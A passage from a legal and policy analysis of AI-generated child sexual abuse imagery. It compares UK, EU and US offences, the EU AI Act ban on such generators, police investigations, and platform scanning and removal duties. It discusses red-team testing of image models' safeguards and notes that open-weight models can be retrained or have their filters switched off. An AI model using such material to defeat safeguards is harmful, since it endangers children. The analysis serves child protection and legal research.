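A person who receives a generator without asking for it has a defence if they do not keep it for an unreasonable time. Someone who possesses or supplies one without knowing or having reason to suspect what it is also has a defence. The accused must prove either defence. Other defences cover criminal investigations, the intelligence services and Ofcom's online safety work. A hosting company is not liable if it did not know what a user had stored and removed it promptly once it did. The Act also lets ministers authorise other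 organisations to hold such models for testing, which could help developers and child-protection bodies find weaknesses before offenders do.

The government says the offence will not criminalise AI developers. The statute does not exempt them by name, but it covers only things "made or adapted for use for" creating abuse images. A general-purpose generator that can be misused should fall outside this wording, while a model trained on recordings of one child's abuse plainly falls within it. Variants built for adult pornography will be harder to classify, because their makers can say they never intended to depict children. Prosecutors will need evidence of purpose, such as the training pictures, an advertisement or the maker's messages.

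The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, but this did not bring the offences in the table into force. Ministers decide when most of the Act takes effect, and DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes that only certain provisions began on 29 June. On 25 August the official text still marked the offences as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. A person can be convicted only for conduct that was an offence at the time, so for each model or manual, prosecutors will have to show that the suspect still had it, or otherwise broke the new rules, after the relevant start date.

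Separate offences cover making and supplying nudify tools. *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (Home Office, October 2026) gives police guidance on them. These offences suit ordinary nudify apps better than the offence on abuse-image generators does, because an app's operator may claim to have built it for pictures of adults.

### The European Union

The EU sets minimum rules, and each member state writes them into its own criminal code. The current rules are in a 2011 directive, which already covers "realistic images" of a child in sexually explicit conduct. Member states must set the maximum prison sentence at one year or more for possession and three years or more for production.

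Countries may exempt a person who produces a realistic image and keeps it solely for private use, provided that the person did not use pornographic material of children to make it and there is no risk that the image will spread. This exemption is optional. Germany, for example, punishes possession of realistic images as well as recordings.

In 2011 the exemption concerned a few people with unusual skill in computer graphics, but now it could apply to anyone with a suitable computer. The condition about source material is also hard to apply to a generated image. If the model's training data contained some abuse images, its user has arguably used them, probably without knowing it. The condition also does not clearly protect a real child whose clothed photo someone has altered, because the original photo is not pornographic material. A court might avoid that result by treating the altered picture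 as a depiction of the real child and not merely a "realistic image", but the wording does not guarantee that it would.

The European Commission proposed a revised directive in February 2024. In June 2025 the European Parliament voted by 599 to 2, with 62 abstentions, for a version that would also criminalise AI systems designed or adapted primarily for child sexual abuse. The exemption for personal use became one of Parliament's main disputes with the Council, which represents the member states. Child-protection groups, including the IWF, wanted it removed. Police cannot check whether a picture shows a real child, or whether anyone else will see it, without first investigating the person. This weakens a possible argument for the exemption, that prison is a severe penalty for a picture that shows no real child and that nobody else will see.

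Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement in June 2026. Both institutions must still formally adopt the text, and member states will then have time to amend their criminal codes. Until they do, national laws based on the 2011 rules continue to apply. If the adopted text keeps the exemption in any form, possessing an image could still be legal in one member state and a crime in another.

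### The same three cases under each system

The table applies the three systems to a photorealistic image of a child who does not exist, a sexual image made from an ordinary photo of a real child, and a model built to produce such images. It assumes that the suspect made the image and has not shared it.

| Case | US federal law | UK law | EU minimum rules of 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic image kept at home | Possession protected in the Seventh Circuit if obscenity law is the basis; a production charge remains possible | A crime to make or possess | A crime, unless the country exempts private use |
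| Altered photo of a real child | A crime to make or possess if it shows sexually explicit conduct | A crime to make or possess if indecent | A crime, though the exemption might apply |
| Model built to produce CSAM | No specific offence in the laws described here | Up to five years once the new offence is in force | No specific offence |

Legal systems differ least on altered photos of real children. The American legal definition of child pornography includes images altered to make an identifiable minor appear to engage in sexually explicit conduct. The Supreme Court did not rule on this provision in *Free Speech Coalition*, but it remarked that such images affect the interests of real children. Several federal appeals courts have since upheld convictions involving them. Most federal cases about AI CSAM have involved altered images of real children, according to Tech Policy Press, so the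 constitutional dispute in the Anderegg case affects only a minority of prosecutions.

American law on fake nudes is narrower than British law. In the US, "sexually explicit conduct" requires at least a lascivious display of the genitals or pubic area, so nudity alone does not qualify. A fake picture of a girl standing naked may therefore fall outside the definition, while a British court would probably find it indecent. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 partly closes this gap by making it a crime to publish a fake intimate picture of a minor in order to humiliate or harass the child, or for sexual gratification. The Act does not apply to someone who makes such a picture without showing it to anyone.

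British law is broad enough to apply to many children as offenders. A 14-year-old who uses a nudify tool on a classmate's photo commits an offence with a maximum sentence meant for adult abusers. Police in England and Wales can record the crime but take no formal action if they decide it would not be in the public interest. This discretion is necessary, but it means the outcome for a pupil may depend heavily on the local force.

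Laws about abuse images are hardest to apply to the AI model itself. American and British law both define an image to include data that a computer can convert into one. A prosecutor might argue that a model trained to reproduce a particular survivor's likeness is such data. This would stretch the definition a long way, because a model, unlike a stored photograph, can produce many different pictures, most of which nobody has yet requested. The British government evidently did not rely on this reading, since it created a new offence. Without such an offence, police can still charge a model's owner over any abuse images in its training set or output, but an owner who has deleted both may escape prosecution.

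### How police found the offenders

Operation Cumberland is the largest police operation known to have focused on AI CSAM. In November 2024, Danish police arrested a man suspected of running an online platform where he distributed AI-generated abuse images he had made. Users paid a small fee for access. Europol, the EU's police agency, then coordinated action against the users in 19 countries, mostly on 26 February 2025. Police identified 273 suspects, arrested 25 people, searched 33 homes and seized 173 devices.

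Police had arrested about 9 per cent of the suspects when Europol announced the results, and Europol expected more arrests. The totals do not show how many suspects were later convicted. Europol said that the lack of national laws on AI-generated material had made the investigation exceptionally difficult. Because the images were fully synthetic, the same conduct might have been a crime in one country but not in another.

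Laws that predate generative AI were enough to convict Hugh Nelson, who made and sold altered images of real children. Greater Manchester Police caught him after he offered to make some for an undercover officer, and in October 2024 a court in Bolton sentenced him to 18 years in prison. Nelson had also encouraged other people to rape children, so his sentence is a poor guide to what a court would impose for AI images alone.

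Police noticed Nelson, Anderegg and the users in Operation Cumberland because they had dealt with a customer, a child or a supplier. The dispute over private possession therefore has limited practical effect. It matters mainly when police have carried out a search for other reasons and possession may be the only charge that prosecutors can prove.

The new British Act lets border officers who reasonably suspect that a traveller is carrying digital CSAM require the traveller to unlock a phone or laptop, then scan it for files in the police's Child Abuse Image Database. A scan takes about 15 seconds. In voluntary trials, officers examined 44 devices, and 70 per cent yielded useful intelligence, a third of which concerned child protection. Such a high rate suggests that officers chose travellers they already had reason to suspect, so it cannot be generalised to all travellers.

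The scan checks a device for known files, so it would miss a newly generated image. But a match with an older recording on the same device would justify a full examination.

### Finding the child

When police seize an unfamiliar image, specialists first check whether they or colleagues abroad have already identified the child. If not, they look for clues to the place and time in the picture or its surroundings. Europol sometimes asks the public to identify an object from the background. A search may take anywhere from minutes to years.

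Synthetic imagery hinders police investigations in different ways depending on whom it shows. If the child does not exist, the room and everything in it may also be invented, leaving investigators with false leads. If the image is a new fake of a known survivor, investigators may suspect that the abuse has resumed or that an unknown recording has surfaced, and may have to contact someone who had hoped never to hear about the case again. If the image is an altered photo of a real child, police may find the child and learn that she has not been physically abused. The search is still worthwhile because she is a victim of the forgery and may be at risk from whoever made it.

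Searches for invented children are likely to take longer than others, because they can never succeed. Suppose a police unit has pictures of 1,000 unidentified children, 50 of whom are AI-generated. It finds every real child, after an average of 20 hours each, and abandons the search for each invented child after 60 hours. The AI-generated children make up 5 per cent of the cases but account for 3,000 of the 22,000 hours, or nearly 14 per cent. In practice, a unit would also fail to find many real children, which would reduce the difference between the two percentages.

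Giving up the search for a victim sooner would save time, but police would miss some real children who are hard to find. Detection software cannot settle whether an image is real, because even the best detectors mistake some photographs for AI images. The suspect's devices are often much better evidence. They may contain the generator, the original clothed photo or a series of failed attempts, and any of these can show within a day how an image was made. Police therefore have far more evidence after an arrest than when a platform reports a single file from an unknown user.

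### The claim that a real recording is fake

A defendant can exploit the same uncertainty by claiming that a genuine recording is AI-generated. In the UK this claim could affect the sentence but does little to prevent a conviction, because an image that appears to be a photograph is illegal either way. In the US it can defeat a child pornography charge if the jury doubts that the child is real. Prosecutors could add an obscenity charge as a precaution, but because of the Anderegg ruling, that no longer works in the Seventh Circuit for an image that the defendant merely kept at home.

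The defence that an image could be virtual is older than generative AI. When Congress passed the 2003 law, it found that defendants in child pornography cases had "almost universally" raised this defence since *Free Speech Coalition*, and that some had succeeded. It also found no substantial evidence that any of the images then in circulation were made without abusing real children. Congress had reason to stress the problem because it was justifying a new law, but its findings suggest that the defence was common but almost never true.

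No one appears to have published a count of how often the claim has come up in court since realistic image generators became available. Reported judgments would undercount it, because most American defendants plead guilty and a lawyer may raise the claim only in plea negotiations. Prosecutors' offices could record in their case files when the claim is raised and whether it led them to drop a charge.

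After 2002, several federal appeals courts held that prosecutors did not need an expert to prove that a child was real, and that jurors could decide by looking at the images. This was reasonable when computer-generated people looked artificial, but it is much less so now that trained analysts can mistake generated images for real ones.

Prosecutors have better evidence in many cases. A police officer who has met the child can testify that the child exists. If a file matches one that a hotline or police force recorded before modern generators appeared, the claim that AI made it is almost impossible to sustain. Other photographs from the same session, or the camera itself, can also help. A false claim of AI is most likely to succeed when the recording is recent and nobody has identified the child, because prosecutors may have none of this evidence.

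## Legal duties on model makers and platforms

Criminal law deals mainly with people who make, share or keep abuse images. Since 2 December 2026, EU law has also banned some of the AI systems that can produce them, including systems whose makers did not intend that use. American law requires platforms to report the CSAM they find and to remove intimate images on request, while the EU is still debating how far platforms may search private messages.

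### The EU ban

The ban is an amendment to the EU's AI Act, and its text is in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A company may not put an AI system on the EU market, or into service there, in either of these cases:

- The intended purpose of the system is to generate or manipulate CSAM.
- CSAM is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of how the system works, without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent this and to correct misuse that comes to light.

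A user breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make such material, so producing it by accident is not a breach. INHOPE points out that the ban applies directly in all 27 member states and can also cover foreign companies that offer their systems in the EU. Prohibited practices carry the AI Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban uses the definition of CSAM in the EU's 2011 criminal law directive, which covers visual material and live performances. It therefore doesn't cover a chatbot that role-plays abuse only in words. A parallel ban covers systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person of any age without their explicit consent.

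### Three products under the second test

Few companies will admit that their product is intended to make CSAM, so most disputes are likely to concern the second test. Foreseeability is easy to establish for a general-purpose image generator that runs on its provider's own servers, because after the Grok case no provider can plausibly claim not to know that users try to undress children in images.

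The term "reproducible" is less clear. Suppose a service produces an illegal image in one of every 100,000 abusive attempts. A tester who saw this happen once probably could not repeat it, yet a million attempts would produce about ten such images. A provider could argue that each image was a chance result, but a regulator could respond that the total is predictable.

The safeguards will cause more argument. The article requires them to "reliably prevent" the outcome, but the recitals, an introduction that helps courts interpret the law, are more lenient. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the outcome or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Examples include cleaning training data, training models to refuse, filtering and detecting abuse. A company could have all of these and still fall short because it cannot show that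 they work, as X and xAI could not before the Dutch court and the Canadian privacy commissioner.

With an open-weight model, the main dispute will be over what counts as "significant technical modification". Switching off the model's filter can hardly count, but retraining the model on new pictures probably does. Using a variant that somebody else has retrained is harder to classify, because the user does almost nothing technical. The person who published the variant may also be a provider under the Act, and if they built it to make CSAM, they fail the first test.

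The recitals require a provider to respond to reported misuse only as far as is reasonable for the system, given how it was released, for example as open source. Developers may argue that this excuses them from correcting copies they no longer control. Regulators can reply that a developer who knows later correction will be impossible must do more before release. The second reading protects children better and fits the requirement to take foreseeable misuse into account.

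A developer that publishes only weights may also argue that it has not released an "AI system", because the AI Act distinguishes a model from a complete system with an interface. The reference to open-source releases suggests that legislators meant to cover them, but a court may have to decide.

The operator of a nudify app has the weakest case, because the app is made to produce fake nudes and the operator must rely on the claim that everyone depicted is a consenting adult. Under the recitals, such a system needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person in the picture. A box ticked by the user does not show that this person consented. The school cases also make it foreseeable that users will upload pictures of children.

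Each ban covers some images that the other may not. The directive's definition of CSAM concentrates on sexual conduct and sexual organs, so it may exclude a fake picture of a topless 15-year-old, but the ban on intimate images covers exposed female breasts. The CSAM ban also protects children who cannot be identified.

### When a successful test is a crime

To show that safeguards work, a developer has to try to defeat them. If the attempt succeeds, the developer has made CSAM, which in many countries is a serious crime whatever the motive.

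Counting a model's refusals is legally safe but not enough, and a convincing test takes many attempts. A developer who makes 300 attempts without getting an illegal image can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 1 per cent. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attempts, and a model with poor safeguards could produce thousands of illegal images during the test.

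In November 2025 the British government acknowledged that criminal liability prevented developers from testing their models. It announced in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) that designated bodies, including AI developers and child-protection organisations such as the IWF, would be able to test models lawfully. These "authorised testers" could examine a model before its release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

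The government also planned a group of experts to oversee the testing. According to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025), the group would make sure that testers protect sensitive data, prevent illegal images from leaking and support researchers distressed by the work. Without these safeguards, a test site could become a large new collection of abuse imagery. Testers could reduce the risk further by deleting each image as soon as they had recorded the result.

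The testing scheme became law in April under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, but it protects testers only once ministers have authorised them. Anyone else would have to rely on the Act's narrower defences, and any images a test produced would still fall under the older law on abuse images.

The BBC reports that some campaigners thought the government should do more. One weakness of the scheme is that it permits tests but does not require them, so a developer that suspects its model would fail has little reason to invite a tester. Parliament could require an independent test before the release of any model that generates photorealistic images of people, but this would make sense only once there were enough authorised testers to avoid long delays.

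The EU has only partly resolved the legal risk of testing safeguards. Under the recitals to its ban, testing is legitimate where national law provides a defence for people who act with a lawful purpose. In a country without a suitable defence, a developer may commit a crime by testing its safeguards, even though it must be able to demonstrate that they work.

American developers face a similar difficulty. Federal law offers a defence to someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys or reports them, but that defence covers only possession. The Anderegg ruling does not help them either, because it left the production charge in place.

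The PROACTIV AI Data Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would encourage developers to screen training data for known abuse images and would limit the liability of those who follow voluntary standards. This would reduce the legal risk of cleaning a dataset but would not protect someone who generates an image to test a finished model. To match the British scheme, Congress would also have to protect the making of test images, preferably only for named organisations under supervision, because offenders could too easily claim a general defence for "research".

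### Reporting without a duty to search

American companies must report CSAM to NCMEC once they know about it, but federal law does not require them to look for it. A company that does not scan its servers may therefore never learn of material it would have to report.

Congress has a constitutional reason to let companies decide whether to search users' files. The Fourth Amendment generally requires the authorities to get a warrant before they search private files, but it does not restrict a company that searches on its own initiative. If the government requires the search, a court may treat the company as the government's agent and exclude the evidence from trial.

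Pfefferkorn argues in Techdirt's *The Trump FTC’s War On Porn* (2025) that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has created this danger. The FTC had accused Aylo, which owns Pornhub, of doing too little to block CSAM, and reached a settlement with it. Pfefferkorn predicts that accused offenders will go free as a result. The most direct risk is to evidence from Aylo's own sites, but defence lawyers could also argue that other companies now scan because they fear similar treatment, which could make some offenders harder to convict.

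The duty to report also does little about open-weight models, because a developer who only publishes weights does not learn of offences committed with them. More than 1,900 companies now report to NCMEC, according to Thorn's *A new child safety gap in Europe and why it matters everywhere*, but having many more companies report would not solve this problem.

### Removal within 48 hours

The US Take It Down Act gives victims a way to have images removed without waiting for a criminal case. The FTC (2026) explains that since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to offer a way to request the removal of intimate images published without consent, and to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, along with known identical copies. The duty covers AI fakes as well as real pictures. It applies to websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for users' content, according to Orrick's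 *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

The maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per violation. If each ignored request counted as one violation, a platform that ignored 1,000 could owe about $53 million. The FTC also takes complaints from the public. Its *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) suggests that platforms give each request a number and keep the victim informed, which would help a child prove that a platform had missed the deadline.

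A 48-hour removal deadline is long for a pupil whose classmates are sharing a fake nude, but it is far better than having a request ignored. A more serious weakness is that the duty covers only identical copies. If someone crops the picture and posts it again, the victim may have to make a new request unless the platform chooses to use perceptual hashes, which can match altered copies.

Civil-liberties critics object that the law encourages platforms to remove too much, because they risk a large penalty if they leave up an illegal image but usually lose little if they take down a lawful one. A person could exploit this by falsely reporting a news photograph or a lawful picture of an adult. The objection is much weaker when the image shows a naked child, since there is rarely a good reason to keep such an image online while someone checks the request. A platform could reduce the harm from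 mistakes by hiding a disputed picture at once and restoring it after review if it proves lawful.

### Nudify tools in the United States and Britain

In May 2026 the FTC took its first enforcement step against nudify services. It warned 12 websites to comply with the Act, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). The FTC objected that the sites gave people no way to request removal, but said its letter was not a formal finding of a violation. No lawsuit over the removal duty appears to have followed so far.

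The removal duty is poorly suited to stopping these services. If a site sends a fake picture to its user and never displays it publicly, the victim has nothing to ask the site to remove. The site could handle every complaint properly and still go on producing fakes. The Act punishes people who publish such images, but it does not ban the software that makes them.

In British law, it is an offence to make or supply nudify tools and abuse-image generators. For abuse-image generators, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extends liability to directors and other senior officers who consent to a company's offence or connive in it. According to Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a company can also now be held responsible for a crime that a senior manager commits within the scope of their authority, a principle that used to apply only to economic crimes.

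Personal liability may deter a director who would treat a fine as a business expense, but it will do little against an anonymous operator abroad. App stores and payment companies could put more pressure on such operators, because a nudify business needs customers and a way to charge them.

### Permission to scan private messages in the EU

In December 2020, EU rules protecting the confidentiality of messages began to cover webmail and messaging apps, where several companies were already scanning for CSAM. The EU then created a temporary exception that allowed companies to keep scanning but did not require it.

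| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2021 | The exception begins |
| 2024 | The EU extends it to 3 April 2026 |
| 26 March 2026 | The European Parliament rejects another extension by 311 votes to 228 |
| 3 April 2026 | The exception lapses |
| 31 July 2026 | A new exception takes effect |
| 3 April 2028 | The new exception expires |

Europalov's *Kommunikasjonsverndirektivet* (2026) reproduces the conditions that the regulation sets for the new exception. Companies should use the least intrusive technology available and keep errors to a minimum. Software may scan text only for patterns that point to abuse and must not be able to work out what a conversation is about. Companies must also publish their error rates, with the first reports due by the end of January 2027. These reports could fill some of the gaps in the evidence on classifiers if companies give separate rates for hash matching,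 new images and grooming.

Amendments that Parliament adopted on 9 July exclude end-to-end encrypted messages from the new exception, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*.

Birgit Sippel, who led Parliament's work on the extension, wanted to limit scanning further, to known images with a hash and material that somebody had flagged. She argues in European Interest's *Parliament supports extending voluntary online child sexual abuse rules* that such limits are proportionate and would help the rules survive a court challenge. The IWF's *EU Failure on Child Safety* argues against them because a company restricted to known material would miss new AI images. The law that took effect in July still allows companies to look for new images and grooming.

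### What the lapse did to reports

Child-protection groups warned that the lapse would leave police without leads. Their main evidence came from an earlier gap in late 2020, when companies were unsure whether they could still scan. Reports to NCMEC from EU-based accounts then fell by 58 per cent in 18 weeks, according to the IWF. The IWF cites this figure in its account of the recent lapse, but the figure does not measure what happened in 2026.

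The best data from 2026 are German. *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026) reports that the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) had predicted a drastic fall in reports but was still receiving more than 10,000 a month in June. The number had fallen slightly, but the BKA said that such figures often fluctuated and that it could not establish a specific link between the decrease and the lapse.

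The likely reason is that some of the largest companies kept scanning. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced that they would continue, and relied on other legal grounds, such as the EU's Digital Services Act or their own terms of service. The German figures show that a legal gap need not make companies stop scanning, though reporting can suffer badly when they do, as the 2020 figure shows.

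The figures cover one country for less than three months, which is too little to support Meister's conclusion that the exception is unnecessary. Large companies may accept a legal risk for a short time that they would not accept for years, and a small company without a legal department may not accept it at all. NCMEC could settle much of this by publishing monthly report counts for each EU country and company from January to September 2026. If smaller companies' reports fell sharply after 3 April and recovered in August, the exception mattered even though the German total hardly changed.

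Only slightly more than half of the reports that reached the BKA concerned anything criminal under German law. Donata Vogtschmidt, an opposition member of the German parliament, calls the rest false reports and objects that they intrude on the privacy of minors in particular. Not all of them are software errors, because a picture can be illegal in the United States, where NCMEC works, and lawful in Germany. The person in that case may still find it intrusive that a police officer examines their private picture.

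### The permanent regulation

The European Commission proposed permanent rules in May 2022, including orders that would force companies to scan even encrypted messages. The Council later dropped compulsory scanning from its position. Negotiations with Parliament began in December 2025, and a sixth round at the end of September 2026 ended without agreement on private chats, according to Rudl (2026) in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*.

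*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) reports that negotiators have provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content from scanning. They still disagree about whether companies may look for new images and grooming, and about whose messages they may scan. Parliament wants scanning to target particular users and require a judge's permission. The Council and the Commission disagree with Parliament, according to Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026). Important points were still open on 2 December, and negotiators hope to finish on 8 December, according to Reuter's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026).

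In *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, Breyer (2026), who campaigns against the proposal, reports that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists have urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning. Even when companies act in good faith, scanning everyone's messages intrudes on the privacy of millions of people whom nobody suspects of anything.

Supporters reply that police often have no suspect until a scan finds an image, so if judges could permit scanning only of known suspects, it would rarely lead police to new offenders. The IWF also cites a 2025 poll in which 88 per cent of more than 6,000 adults in Germany, Italy and Poland wanted their governments to back an EU law against online child sexual abuse. As with ECPAT's 2021 survey, people who support that aim may not support scanning.

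The law could set different rules for different detection technologies. The error rates that Google and Yubo reported suggest that a classifier's flag is weaker evidence than a hash match. That supports allowing hash matching on all unencrypted messages but requiring a judge's approval, or at least some specific ground for suspicion, before software searches private conversations for new images or grooming. Under these rules, however, most newly generated AI images in private messages would go undetected until someone reported them.
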